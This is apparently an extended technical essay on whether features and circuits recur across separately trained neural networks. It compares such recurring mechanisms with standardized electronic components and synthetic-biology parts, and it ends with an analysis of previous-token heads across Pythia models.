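# Universality of Features and Circuits in Neural Networks as a Substitute for Standardized Components

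## Features, circuits and the claim that they recur

Universality is the hypothesis that artificial neural networks trained separately, from different random starting points or even on different data, develop analogous internal parts. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

The claim matters in practice because it could help with prediction. Engineers can predict much about a machine that nobody has built yet, partly because they know its components from other machines. Neural networks don't come with a list of known components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. If the same internal parts recur anyway, what researchers learn by taking one network apart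 might hold for networks they have never examined.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image or a text enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The layer's output is a list of numbers called activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error in the network's output. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

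The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are 500 numbers, so they define a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, some of which can be negative. Most of the field's vocabulary is based on this picture.

The early work on universality used convolutional networks for images, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this stream through two kinds of parts. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the vector at one token with the vectors at others, turns the comparison into proportions, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens in those proportions. An MLP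 (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, expanding the vector into a larger set of neurons, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which Barez and colleagues draw on, points out that the stream at any depth is, apart from a rescaling step, the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and blocks have added so far, so a researcher can study each contribution by itself.

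A neural network's weights start at random values, and its training examples usually arrive in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so two seeds give two networks with the same architecture and training data but different final weights. Comparing the two weight by weight doesn't work, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons and moving their connections with them leaves the network's computation unchanged. Neuron 17 in one network therefore has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other, and researchers have to work out which parts correspond.

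### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a team then at OpenAI, describes such neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The team called them "curve detectors" based on several pieces of evidence. When the team generated images to make one of these neurons respond as strongly as possible, curves appeared. The photographs that activated the neuron most contained curves at the expected angle, and when the team rotated one of those photographs, the neuron's response faded while that of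 the detector for the neighbouring orientation rose.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether a subtle resemblance between cats and cars could explain this, and found that the neuron responds to whiskers and furry legs and, separately, to shiny car fronts.

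The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a network can store two features that are never negative in one number, h, as their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h then reads the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h reads the second. If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and the readings are correctly 0.8 and 0. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and both readings are wrong, an error called interference. When each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, they occur together in only one out of ten thousand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, for two features in one dimension, the share of their variation that a ReLU readout misses shrinks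 towards zero as the features become rarer, while every purely linear readout misses at least half.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. If a network has no more features than neurons, the features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron can then respond to several features even though no two features overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions and how well a decoder can recover the features from them, not by what single neurons do. InceptionV1 provides more direct evidence. One of its layers contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models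 as a hypothesis.

If features overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to separate them. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained on the activations of the network under study. The SAE maps an activation vector h to a much longer vector z, whose entries are mostly zero, and then approximates h as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, weighted by the entries of z. Standard training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z, which pushes the SAE to use few directions for each activation. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature, and researchers infer its meaning from the inputs for which its entry in z is largest.

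The entries in an SAE's dictionary are only candidate features. An entry for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific entry for that word includes part of the same direction. A larger SAE may also split one entry into several. Comparing networks is harder still because an SAE's entries depend on its own random seed. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half of their features, and the shared ones tend to be frequent and clear. So when SAEs trained on two networks find different features, the difference may come from the networks or from the SAEs.

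### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a subgraph of a network (some of its parts and the connections between them) that carries out an identifiable computation. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 get most of their input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues found that the weights between a crude detector and a full one with the same orientation are positive along the shape of the curve. A small piece of curve with the right tangent at any point along that shape therefore raises the full detector's response. Crude detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. The team then set the weights by hand from this description, without copying the trained ones, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

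A standard example from transformers is the continuation of repeated text. After the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, two attention heads do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. The later head, called an induction head, uses that information to attend from the second B to the position of C, and raises the probability of C.

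Reading weights becomes impractical in large models, so researchers rely more on interventions. In ablation, they disable a part of the network, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measure what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on "The capital of France is", then on the same sentence about Italy, and during the second run they replace one part's activation with its value from the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that part had a causal role in carrying the information about the country. Researchers can use the same techniques to test a whole circuit by keeping it intact and replacing the activations of everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness on that task is how much of the original behaviour remains.

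*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. A circuit that explains how a network handles one kind of sentence does not by itself explain what the same heads do elsewhere. This report uses "mechanism" to mean a feature, neuron or circuit together with what it does in the network.

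### The claim of universality

Five years before *Zoom In*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* (2015) whether separately trained networks learn the same things. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization, all modelled on AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. The four were almost equally accurate, scoring between 58.65 and 58.84 percent on the validation images. The researchers recorded every neuron's activations over those images. Then, for each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most with its own.

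Some pairs of neurons matched almost perfectly, but many neurons had no good match, and matches were generally worse in deeper layers. In the first convolutional layer, 17 percent of the neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The figure rose to 37 percent in the second layer, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. Replacing correlation with a more general measure of statistical dependence gave similar results.

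A neuron with no match in another network may still carry information that the other network represents, since two networks can divide the same information among their neurons differently. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron in one network from a small weighted group of neurons in the other. About five neurons per prediction gave a reasonable fit in the first layer, and two or three did in the second. They concluded that the networks shared small subspaces of activation space but not the particular neurons that span them. Predictions for the three deeper layers were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons used, and the team could not explain why. Overall, they found that multiple networks reliably learn some features but not others.

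Olah and colleagues made a bolder claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the last of three in their essay, after the claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits. They called all three speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

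They did not think correlation studies had settled the matter. A detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies will correlate strongly over a set of photographs, even though they are different features. They thought a proper test would first characterize several features in detail and show that those features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. It would then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. They had not done this, and said they could offer only "anecdotal" evidence.

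The team's evidence was two families of neurons found in four vision architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. One family was curve detectors. The other was high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a small region is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. The second family is arguably the better evidence, because nobody on the team had thought of such detectors before seeing them, whereas anyone might expect a vision system to contain curve detectors, and biologists had already found those in animals. The team also saw some low-level features again in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, rather than the usual ImageNet photographs.

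These are instances of recurrence, meaning that the same type of mechanism appeared in several networks, whatever the reason. Universality is a much larger claim. A display of matching neurons from four networks shows that each network has such a detector, but not how many other features would have failed the same search. Both families also belong to the early layers of image classifiers, where Li and colleagues had found the most agreement.

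A follow-up in the same series, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), came closer to the proper test for this one family of features. It found the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 at nearly the same relative depth as in InceptionV1, between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. It also examined the weights that feed them in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another Inception model. In each case the inputs fell into the same two groups, one responding to high frequencies and one to low, with opposite effects on the two sides of the detector. The circuit recurred along with the feature, as the claim about circuits requires, but this was a single small circuit in a handful of related networks.

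Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in one model after another. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society, study those, and hope that those models stopped changing every year. In intermediate cases, some lessons would transfer between models and others would have to be learned again for each one. In a later note, *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) expected universality to hold "to at least some extent" and described each feature discovered as a stable foothold in future models. The survey by Barez and colleagues still lists universality as an unproven hypothesis, with better support for recurring patterns of computation than for identical internal representations.

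With a periodic table of features, researchers would know what to look for in a new network. Engineers can do more with a known component, because its measured behaviour helps them predict what an untested machine will do. Could recurring mechanisms help researchers predict what untested networks will do in the same way?

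## What standardized components contribute to engineering extrapolation

Engineers can calculate the behaviour of an untested machine from the behaviour of its parts because most of the parts are standardized components. A standardized component is a part that its manufacturer makes to a published specification, so that any specimen can replace another. That short definition contains five requirements:

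1. The part has a stated function, with tolerances.
2. The manufacturer has tested it over a stated range of operating conditions.
3. It affects other parts only through defined connections.
4. A known rule gives the behaviour of an assembly from the behaviour of its parts.
5. The manufacturer controls production, so that the next specimen resembles the ones tested.

### A voltage divider

Two resistors are enough to show how the requirements work together. Connect them in series across a 10-volt supply and take the output across the lower one, R₂. The same current flows through both, so by Ohm's law each takes a share of the voltage in proportion to its resistance:

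V = 10 × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂)

If both resistors are 10 kΩ (10,000 ohms), the output is 5 V. With a 1 percent tolerance, each resistance lies between 9.9 and 10.1 kΩ. The output is lowest, at 4.95 V, when R₁ is 10.1 kΩ and R₂ is 9.9 kΩ, and highest, at 5.05 V, when those values are swapped. The engineer knows these limits before picking two particular resistors.

When a third part, a 10 kΩ load, is connected across the output, it is in parallel with R₂, and the two act like a single 5 kΩ resistance. The output falls to 10 × 5/15, or about 3.33 V. If the load also has a tolerance of 1 percent, the output lies between 3.29 and 3.38 V.

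The loaded circuit no longer halves the voltage, although neither of the original resistors has changed. Its output is a third lower than the description "a thing that turns 10 V into 5 V" would predict. But the resistors' specifications, together with the rule for combining them, predict the loaded output as accurately as the unloaded one. They can also be used to find a remedy. With 1 kΩ resistors in the divider, the same load lowers the output only to 4.76 V, although the unloaded divider then draws ten times as much current.

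### What each requirement contributes

Tolerances turn a prediction into a range, so an engineer can check whether the worst combination of parts is still acceptable. With resistors of 20 percent tolerance, the unloaded divider could deliver anything from 4 to 6 V. That might be fine for an indicator lamp but useless as a reference voltage for a measuring instrument.

The calculation applies only within a range of operating conditions. In the 10-volt divider, each resistor gives off 2.5 milliwatts of heat, a hundredth of what a common quarter-watt resistor can handle. On a 200-volt supply, each would give off 1 watt and overheat. The formula would still give 100 V, but the overheating would make that result unreliable.

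Engineers can use a part whose behaviour varies across its operating range, as long as they know how it varies. *Measuring the activity of BioBrick promoters using an in vivo reference standard* (Kelly, Rubin and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of thermal expansion. Stainless steel lengthens by 17.3 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius of warming, so a builder can work out that a ten-metre beam will grow by about 5 millimetres when it warms by 30 degrees, and leave a gap of that size.

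When components have defined connections, an engineer knows what to leave out of a calculation. A resistor interacts with the rest of a simple circuit through its two leads, so the engineer can ignore its colour, its position on the board and whatever is next to it.

Engineers extrapolate to new assemblies by using a rule that computes an assembly's behavior from its components. Ohm's law and the laws for adding currents and voltages apply even to circuits that nobody has drawn yet. Without these laws, a catalogue of resistors would only describe how each resistor behaves on its own.

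Controlled production lets an engineer apply a manufacturer's published measurements to a particular resistor, even though most of those measurements come from other resistors. The same process made them all, and the manufacturer would have rejected this one if it had deviated too far.

Engineers still test whole assemblies, because designers make mistakes and because heat, vibration and stray electromagnetic fields pass between parts that the design shows as unconnected. Aircraft makers bend the wings of a complete airframe, car makers crash complete cars, and electronics firms measure the radio interference from finished devices. Knowing how components behave lets engineers rule out most bad designs on paper before those tests and see where the remaining ones are likely to fail. It would be unfair to expect more than this from recurring mechanisms in neural networks.

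### Similarity found and similarity imposed

Standardized components are similar because manufacturers build them to a specification and check them against it. If a 10 kΩ resistor with a 1 percent tolerance measures 10.3 kΩ, the manufacturer discards it or sells it as something else. Researchers find similar features in different neural networks, but no one specifies those features in advance, so no one rejects an image classifier because its curve detectors are odd.

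A structure that recurs without being standardized can still support prediction. Surgeons expect a patient's heart to have four chambers and sit slightly left of centre, even if nobody has opened that patient's chest before. They are nearly always right, although no one makes hearts to a specification. Roughly one person in ten thousand has the mirror-image arrangement, which doctors know only from examining a great many people. The expectation works because humans share their ancestry and development, and it fails for an octopus, which has three hearts.

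Anatomy therefore shows that we can predict what is inside an unopened system even if its parts aren't standardized. But engineering is more demanding than surgery in this respect, because an engineer has to predict what familiar parts will do in an arrangement that has never existed, not just that a familiar part will be in its usual place. That also requires knowing how the parts are connected and the rule for combining them. Synthetic biology tried to get from the surgeon's kind of knowledge to the engineer's.

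### Standardizing parts that evolved

Synthetic biologists give living cells new functions by combining pieces of DNA, most of which evolved to serve the needs of some organism. A promoter is a piece where the enzyme RNA polymerase begins copying a gene into messenger RNA, and a ribosome binding site is a piece that affects how much protein the cell makes from that RNA. Engineers commonly assemble the pieces on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put it into the bacterium *E. coli*. They call the host cell a chassis.

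Canton (2008), in *Engineering the interface between cellular chassis and synthetic biological systems*, an MIT doctoral thesis, distinguished two things that a standard for biological parts might achieve. The first is physical composition, which means that the parts can be joined. The BioBrick standard largely solved this by giving every part the same short sequences at its ends, so that two joined BioBricks form a longer piece with those same ends, which can be joined again. The second is functional composition, which means that the joined parts work as an engineer would expect from their separate behaviour. This is much harder. Kelwick, MacDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Developments in the Tools and Methodologies of Synthetic Biology*, reported that the main public registry held over 12,000 parts, most of them uncharacterized, and that it was generally easier to assemble a circuit from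 many parts than to predict how they would interact.

#### A datasheet for a receiver

Canton, Ania Labno and Drew Endy described one genetic device, BBa_F2620, the way an electronics firm describes a chip. The device is a receiver for 3OC6HSL, a chemical signal that bacteria use to communicate, and is built from five BioBrick parts. One promoter drives production of a protein called LuxR. When 3OC6HSL enters the cell, it activates LuxR, which then switches on a second promoter. The device's output is the number of RNA polymerases leaving that second promoter per second. Canton chose this unit because many other genetic devices can take such a flow as their input, much as electronic parts accept a voltage.

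Nobody could observe the flow directly. The team attached a reporter device that makes green fluorescent protein, measured how fast the cells produced the protein, and used a model of the reporter to work back to the receiver's output. The results fitted a standard S-shaped curve:

P = 6.6 × Sⁿ / (Kⁿ + Sⁿ)

Here P is the output per cell, S is the concentration of the signal, K is the concentration that gives half the maximum output (1.5 nanomolar) and n is the steepness of the curve (1.6). The output is 3.3 polymerases per second at 1.5 nanomolar, about 0.16 at a tenth of that concentration and about 6.4 at ten times that concentration. An engineer could use the curve to judge whether a given sender would switch the receiver on.

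The team also measured speed, selectivity, durability and the demand on the host. The receiver responded in under a minute, but the receiver and reporter together took about six, mostly because the fluorescent protein takes time to mature. Signal molecules with side chains similar in length to the intended signal's also triggered the receiver, but those with the shortest and longest chains hardly did. Canton and Labno (2008), in *BBa_F2620 3OC6HSL PoPS Receiver*, put these results on a single sheet with the test conditions: one growth medium, 37 °C, one plasmid and one strain of *E. coli*. They described compatibility with other strains, plasmids and output devices only qualitatively.

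The sheet gives a stated function, defined connections and part of an operating range. Its uncertainties, such as the margin of 0.3 on the output of 6.6, come from the limits of the team's estimates. They are not tolerances like the resistor's 1 percent, because no manufacturer had agreed to reject receivers that fell outside them.

Production also posed a problem, because mutants arise as cells copy their DNA and divide. The receiver kept working for 92 doublings of the culture with no signal present, but at high signal more than half of the cells had stopped working within 74 doublings. A deletion between two DNA sequences that happened to match, one in the receiver and one in the reporter, caused the failure. Canton described this failure as specific to the combination, so testing either device alone would not have revealed it.

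Most earlier receivers built on the same natural system had similar switching points, but in two studies the switching point differed from the others by a factor of 100 or more. Canton thought this was probably because those two used LuxR proteins from different natural isolates, with a quarter of their amino acids different. A biologist would reasonably classify all of these devices as receivers based on LuxR, but someone who measured one and assumed the same numbers for the next could have been badly wrong.

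#### Measuring against a reference

Laboratories that measure the same part under different conditions need a way to compare their results. Kelly and colleagues noted that researchers had characterized fewer than 50 of the more than 500 promoters then in the registry, and by methods whose results could not be compared. They tested two promoters under seven combinations of strain, temperature, nutrient and plasmid, again measuring the production of green fluorescent protein. Changing the strain altered production up to twofold, and changing the number of plasmid copies per cell altered it up to threefold.

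The two promoters tended to rise and fall together, so the team made one of them, J23101, the unit and expressed the other as a ratio to it. The reasoning is simple. In their model, the rate S at which a cell makes the fluorescent protein is

S = P × n × ρ × a / (γ × (a + μ))

where P is the promoter's activity, n the number of copies of it, ρ the rate of making protein from RNA, a the rate at which the protein matures, γ the rate at which RNA breaks down and μ the cell's growth rate. If two promoters are on the same kind of plasmid in the same kind of cell and produce the same RNA, then n, ρ, a and γ are equal for both and cancel when one S is divided by the other. Growth rates can differ slightly. With the most extreme rates the team saw, 0.5 and 0.9 per hour against a maturation rate of 6.48, the difference would shift the ratio by about 6 percent.

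The second promoter's ratio did vary less than its raw measurements across the seven conditions. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) was 17.5 percent for the ratio and 39.1 percent for the raw measurements. Seven laboratories then measured a common set of promoters with their own equipment. For three of the promoters, the results differed less than twofold between laboratories, ranging from 0.14 to 0.23 units, from 0.38 to 0.61, and from 0.77 to 0.96. The fourth was so weak that only one laboratory could distinguish its signal from that of a cell without the reporter.

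This progress is real but limited to measurement. A ratio can stay constant while both of its terms change. When both resistors in the voltage divider warm up and drift by the same percentage, the output voltage stays the same but the current changes. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues cautioned that a promoter with the same relative activity in two conditions may produce different amounts of RNA in them. The cancellation also worked only because they had restricted themselves to promoters that start copying at the same point, with identical DNA after it, so part of the similarity was imposed. Even then, two of the promoters in the collection were not made as designed. They were accidental mutants, probably from errors in DNA synthesis, which the team kept because they worked.

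#### Testing whether the bricks are modular

Four years after the datasheet, Pasotti, Politi and colleagues (2012) tested functional composition directly in *Bottom-Up Engineering of Biological Systems through Standard Bricks*. They worked in three steps of increasing complexity and made all measurements relative to J23101.

They first attached each of five widely used promoters to three different reporters. If a promoter's strength depends only on the promoter, changing the reporter should not affect it. On a plasmid with few copies per cell, the reporter made a significant difference for only one promoter, whose measured strength varied by 22 percent (again a coefficient of variation). On a plasmid with many copies, the two strongest promoters came out up to 4.4 and 2.3 times weaker relative to the reference, probably because so many copies of a strong promoter saturate the cell's machinery.

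Next they put two promoters, each with its own reporter, on one plasmid. The two units were not designed to interact, yet the promoters' strengths varied by up to 33 percent compared with the same promoters alone. The DNA now next to each promoter caused some of this variation, but one promoter still varied by 35 percent when the team left out the cases in which the DNA before the promoter had changed.

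Finally, they connected three kinds of input device to the same output device, an inverter, which makes a lot of fluorescent protein when its input is low and little when its input is high. The inputs were a set of four constant promoters, a promoter controlled by an added chemical, and a LuxR receiver of the same family as BBa_F2620. The team had measured each input alone, so they knew what signal it should deliver. If the parts were modular, the inverter would respond the same way to a given signal whichever device supplied it. Across the three kinds of input, the inverter's maximum output varied by 6 percent, the steepness of its response by 17 percent, and the input level at which it switched by 44 percent.

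All three versions did invert, and their curves had similar shapes. Pasotti and colleagues considered this substantial support for modularity. It supports qualitative prediction better than quantitative prediction, since an engineer could have predicted the kind of circuit but not precisely where it would switch. The conditions were also favourable, because the genes had comparable lengths and all the cultures grew at similar rates. The team expected that less uniform systems might vary more.

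#### The host cell and the neighbours

The receiver, the promoters and the inverter all had effects beyond their defined connections. A synthetic circuit in *E. coli* uses the same polymerases and ribosomes that the cell uses to make its own proteins. When Canton's receiver had a high output, its host grew more slowly, and a change in growth alters the conditions for everything else in the cell. Canton compared this to designing a car whose engine lost torque when somebody turned up the radio. In the second half of the thesis, Canton tries to reduce the problem by giving the circuit polymerases and ribosomes that the host does not use.

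Parts also affect the parts that feed them. Suppose a module produces a protein that binds to DNA and controls other genes. Each binding site an engineer adds downstream ties up some of the protein, which changes the behaviour of the module upstream. Biologists call this retroactivity. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* traces the term to the electronic notion of a load, such as the 10 kΩ load on the voltage divider. *Retroactivity controls the temporal dynamics of gene transcription* (2013) reports an experiment on one gene module, first alone and then connected to downstream clients. Once connected, the module responded selectively to the addition of the controlling chemical versus its removal.

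An electrical engineer can still predict the voltage under load because the specification includes the resistance and the rule covers parallel connections. Biologists can write equations for retroactivity too, but prediction is harder for them because retroactivity occurs alongside competition for shared resources, effects on growth and unidentified regulatory interactions. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* lists all of these among the causes of context dependence. The paper also notes that biological networks contain many frequently repeated motifs, which suggests a modular organization, but that a module's behaviour often depends on its surroundings.

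An unidentified interaction can control a circuit's behavior. In *Oscillations by Minimal Bacterial Suicide Circuits Reveal Hidden Facets of Host-Circuit Physiology*, Marguet, Tanouchi and colleagues (2010) built a circuit from previously described parts, including the gene for LuxR, to kill *E. coli* cells when the population became dense. The population rose and crashed in regular cycles, up to five times in a row. The density sensor did not cause these cycles, although they looked like the result of a working one. Its LuxR gene had a mutation that disabled it, and the cycles continued after the team removed the entire sensing module. The likely cause was the plasmid carrying the toxin gene. It makes more copies of itself as a culture becomes crowded and short of nutrients, and the extra copies of the gene would have made the cells burst, thinning the culture and restarting the cycle. Marguet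 and colleagues concluded that biologists need better ways to assess parts in their final context.

#### How far standardization got

Biologists have since redesigned some parts to make them less sensitive to their surroundings, for example by adding fixed DNA sequences on either side of a promoter. *Advances and Computational Tools towards Predictable Design in Biological Engineering*, a review of such methods, reports that one design for the start of a gene puts relative expression within a factor of two of the target with 93 percent probability. The review describes this as a great improvement. A factor of two is good enough for many purposes, but it is still far less precise than a resistor. *Leaderless Bicistronic Design for Precise and Reliable Control of Gene Expression*, which covers work on another bacterium, starts from the observation that engineers cannot reliably reuse genetic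 parts in new combinations. Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein (2019), in *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, add that a regulatory element will probably work differently in another organism, and that even strains of one species vary widely in their effect on it.

Datasheets themselves did not catch on widely. In *Utilising datasheets for the informed automated design and build*, Exley, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) wrote software that passes information from machine-readable datasheets, introduced in earlier work, to a program for planning experiments. They used it to plan variants of a pathway that makes lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, with different promoters, ribosome binding sites and gene orders. They built 88 of the 810 possible variants, and 41 produced detectable lycopene. The other 47 were not failed predictions, because the aim was to explore the possibilities.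 But failures became more common as the promoters became stronger, probably because of the burden on the host, and gene order had the largest effect on yield. The researchers could not have learned either fact from a ranking of individual parts by strength without testing the assembled pathways.

BioBricks had an advantage over recurring mechanisms in neural networks because a laboratory can copy DNA letter by letter, which lets two teams start with almost the same part. Even then, the part's behavior changed with context. Curve detectors in separately trained networks are not copies of each other, and finding two of them gives no more reason to expect their measurements to match than finding two LuxR receivers did.

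In other ways, networks are much easier to work with than cells. Researchers can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time. A trained network doesn't mutate between experiments. Its hidden interactions can at least be inspected, whereas Marguet and colleagues had to infer the ones in their cells from the yield of plasmid DNA.

### The argument from recurrence

Nobody manufactures features or circuits to a specification, so any case for treating them like components has to rely on something else. The case can take the form of an argument with four premises:

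1. The same mechanisms recur in networks that nobody has examined yet.
2. Researchers can delimit these mechanisms and specify what they do.
3. The mechanisms keep their function with new inputs, in new combinations and in new host networks.
4. Whatever makes the mechanisms recur also operates in the new regime, for instance in much larger networks or under a different kind of training.

Therefore, knowledge of recurring mechanisms supports extrapolation to new networks as knowledge of components supports extrapolation to new machines.

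Without controlled production, extrapolating to unexamined networks depends on features and circuits recurring in them, and a small sample is weak evidence that they do. *Zoom In* shows four vision models, all with curve detectors. Even if those four were a random sample from a large population of networks, up to 53 percent of the population could lack the detectors at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That bound would fall to 26 percent if ten out of ten networks had them, and to 3 percent if a hundred out of a hundred did. These figures also assume that the researchers would have reported a failure to find the detectors.

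Delimiting and specifying a mechanism in a network corresponds to stating a component's function and defining its connections. An engineer can see where a resistor ends, but researchers draw a circuit's boundary themselves when they decide which heads or neurons belong to it, and a part they leave out may still affect the result. The specification also needs more than a name. "Curve detector" is about as specific as "LuxR receiver", and the hundredfold differences among LuxR receivers were not visible at that level of description.

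The requirement that mechanisms keep their function covers the operating range and the rule for assemblies. A mechanism whose behaviour varied with its surroundings in a known way could still meet this requirement, and would serve as well as a constant one. For example, attaching a load changes a resistor's contribution to the output, but an engineer can calculate the change.

Networks have an exact rule for computing the whole from its parts, because the weights determine every output. But using that rule requires all the weights of the new network, and anyone who has those can simply run it. Extrapolation requires a rule that works from the specifications of a limited number of mechanisms. The additive structure of a transformer's residual stream is a start, but later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum, so the effect of one contribution can depend on the others.

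Unlike the other premises, the premise about causes cannot be established by any number of examples from the old regime. A biologist could examine a million human hearts without learning how an octopus's heart works. If researchers know why a mechanism forms, they can ask whether the same reason applies to a new type of network before anyone trains it. Otherwise, they know only that the mechanism has formed every time so far, and they have to assume that the next network is like the earlier ones in the relevant ways. That assumption is in doubt when the network is new in some important way.

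Each of the four premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the shortfalls add up. If each held for nine mechanisms in ten, independently of the rest, all four would hold for 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. They are probably not independent, since a mechanism with a simple function may be easier both to specify and to find again, and this would raise the figure. But a prediction about a whole network would usually depend on several mechanisms, and the chance that all four premises hold for every one of them is lower.

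The argument can also be partly right. If mechanisms recur but change with context, researchers would still know what to look for in a new network, as a surgeon who knows anatomy knows where to cut. If mechanisms keep their function within one family of networks, researchers could make predictions within that family. Matching standardized components would require more, because engineers use them to predict quantities as well as kinds of behavior, including in arrangements that nobody has tried.

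To count how often a mechanism recurs, researchers need a way to decide whether two networks have the same one. Engineers can use an ohmmeter to check whether two resistors match, but whether two features or circuits match depends on which similarities count: what the parts respond to, how they are connected, or what they cause.

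## What it means for two networks to share a mechanism

Researchers who find a circuit usually report where it is. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that attention heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a language model track noun phrases. If someone retrained that model with a new seed, heads 1 and 2 would be no more likely to do this than any others in the layer, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons. The layer number is meaningful, though, because layer 4 can use what earlier layers have computed.

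A claim that another network has "the same circuit" therefore needs some criterion other than the heads' numbers.

### Five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are alike. They compare cells in different brains by the genes they express, their connections and the timing of their activity. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five similar axes of comparison for language models. For each axis, the table gives a claim it would support and Trott's assessment of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text.

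| Axis | Example of a claim | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do X exist in all the models examined | Present in models of various sizes |
| Positional | Heads that do X are halfway through every model | Similar relative depth |
| Developmental | Heads that do X form after 2 billion tokens of training | Similar course of development |
| Relational | Heads that do X are in the layer just after heads that do Y | Work with a previous-token head |
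| Configurational | Heads that do X occupy the same region in the space of possible weights | No study known to Trott |

Induction heads do well on four of the five, although the relational match follows partly from the definition. Researchers define an induction head by its role in a circuit with a previous-token head, so a head that continued repeated text in some other way might not count as one.

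Trott treats function as the minimum standard. Two circuits with the same function are more convincingly the same if they also form at the same time or in the same place. Timing and position also support different predictions. A researcher can use a mechanism's usual position to decide where to look for it in a finished network, and a developer could use the time it usually forms to estimate when a network still in training will acquire it.

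### Previous-token heads in 36 networks

Trott tested the positional and developmental axes on heads that attend to the previous token. These heads are simple and help predict text, so even small models should have them. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with copies saved during training. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and examined each of the 36 networks at 16 points in training.

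The networks read sentences from ten English stories. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, Trott calculated

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. In a five-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, R_h is 0.85.

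The developmental comparison used the highest-scoring head in each network. At all four sizes, this score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all the networks, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, explained 95 percent of the variation. The average correlation between two networks' curves was 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Larger networks started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and peaked higher.

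These correlations may overstate the agreement. Most of the 16 points are at or before step 1,000, and any two curves that stay flat that long and then rise will correlate strongly. The saved copies are also far apart around the onset, which the fitted curve puts somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000. And all 36 networks learned from the same data. Trott chose this easy case deliberately, reasoning that findings that don't generalize here are unlikely to generalize anywhere. The consistent timing across a nearly thirtyfold range of sizes is still informative.

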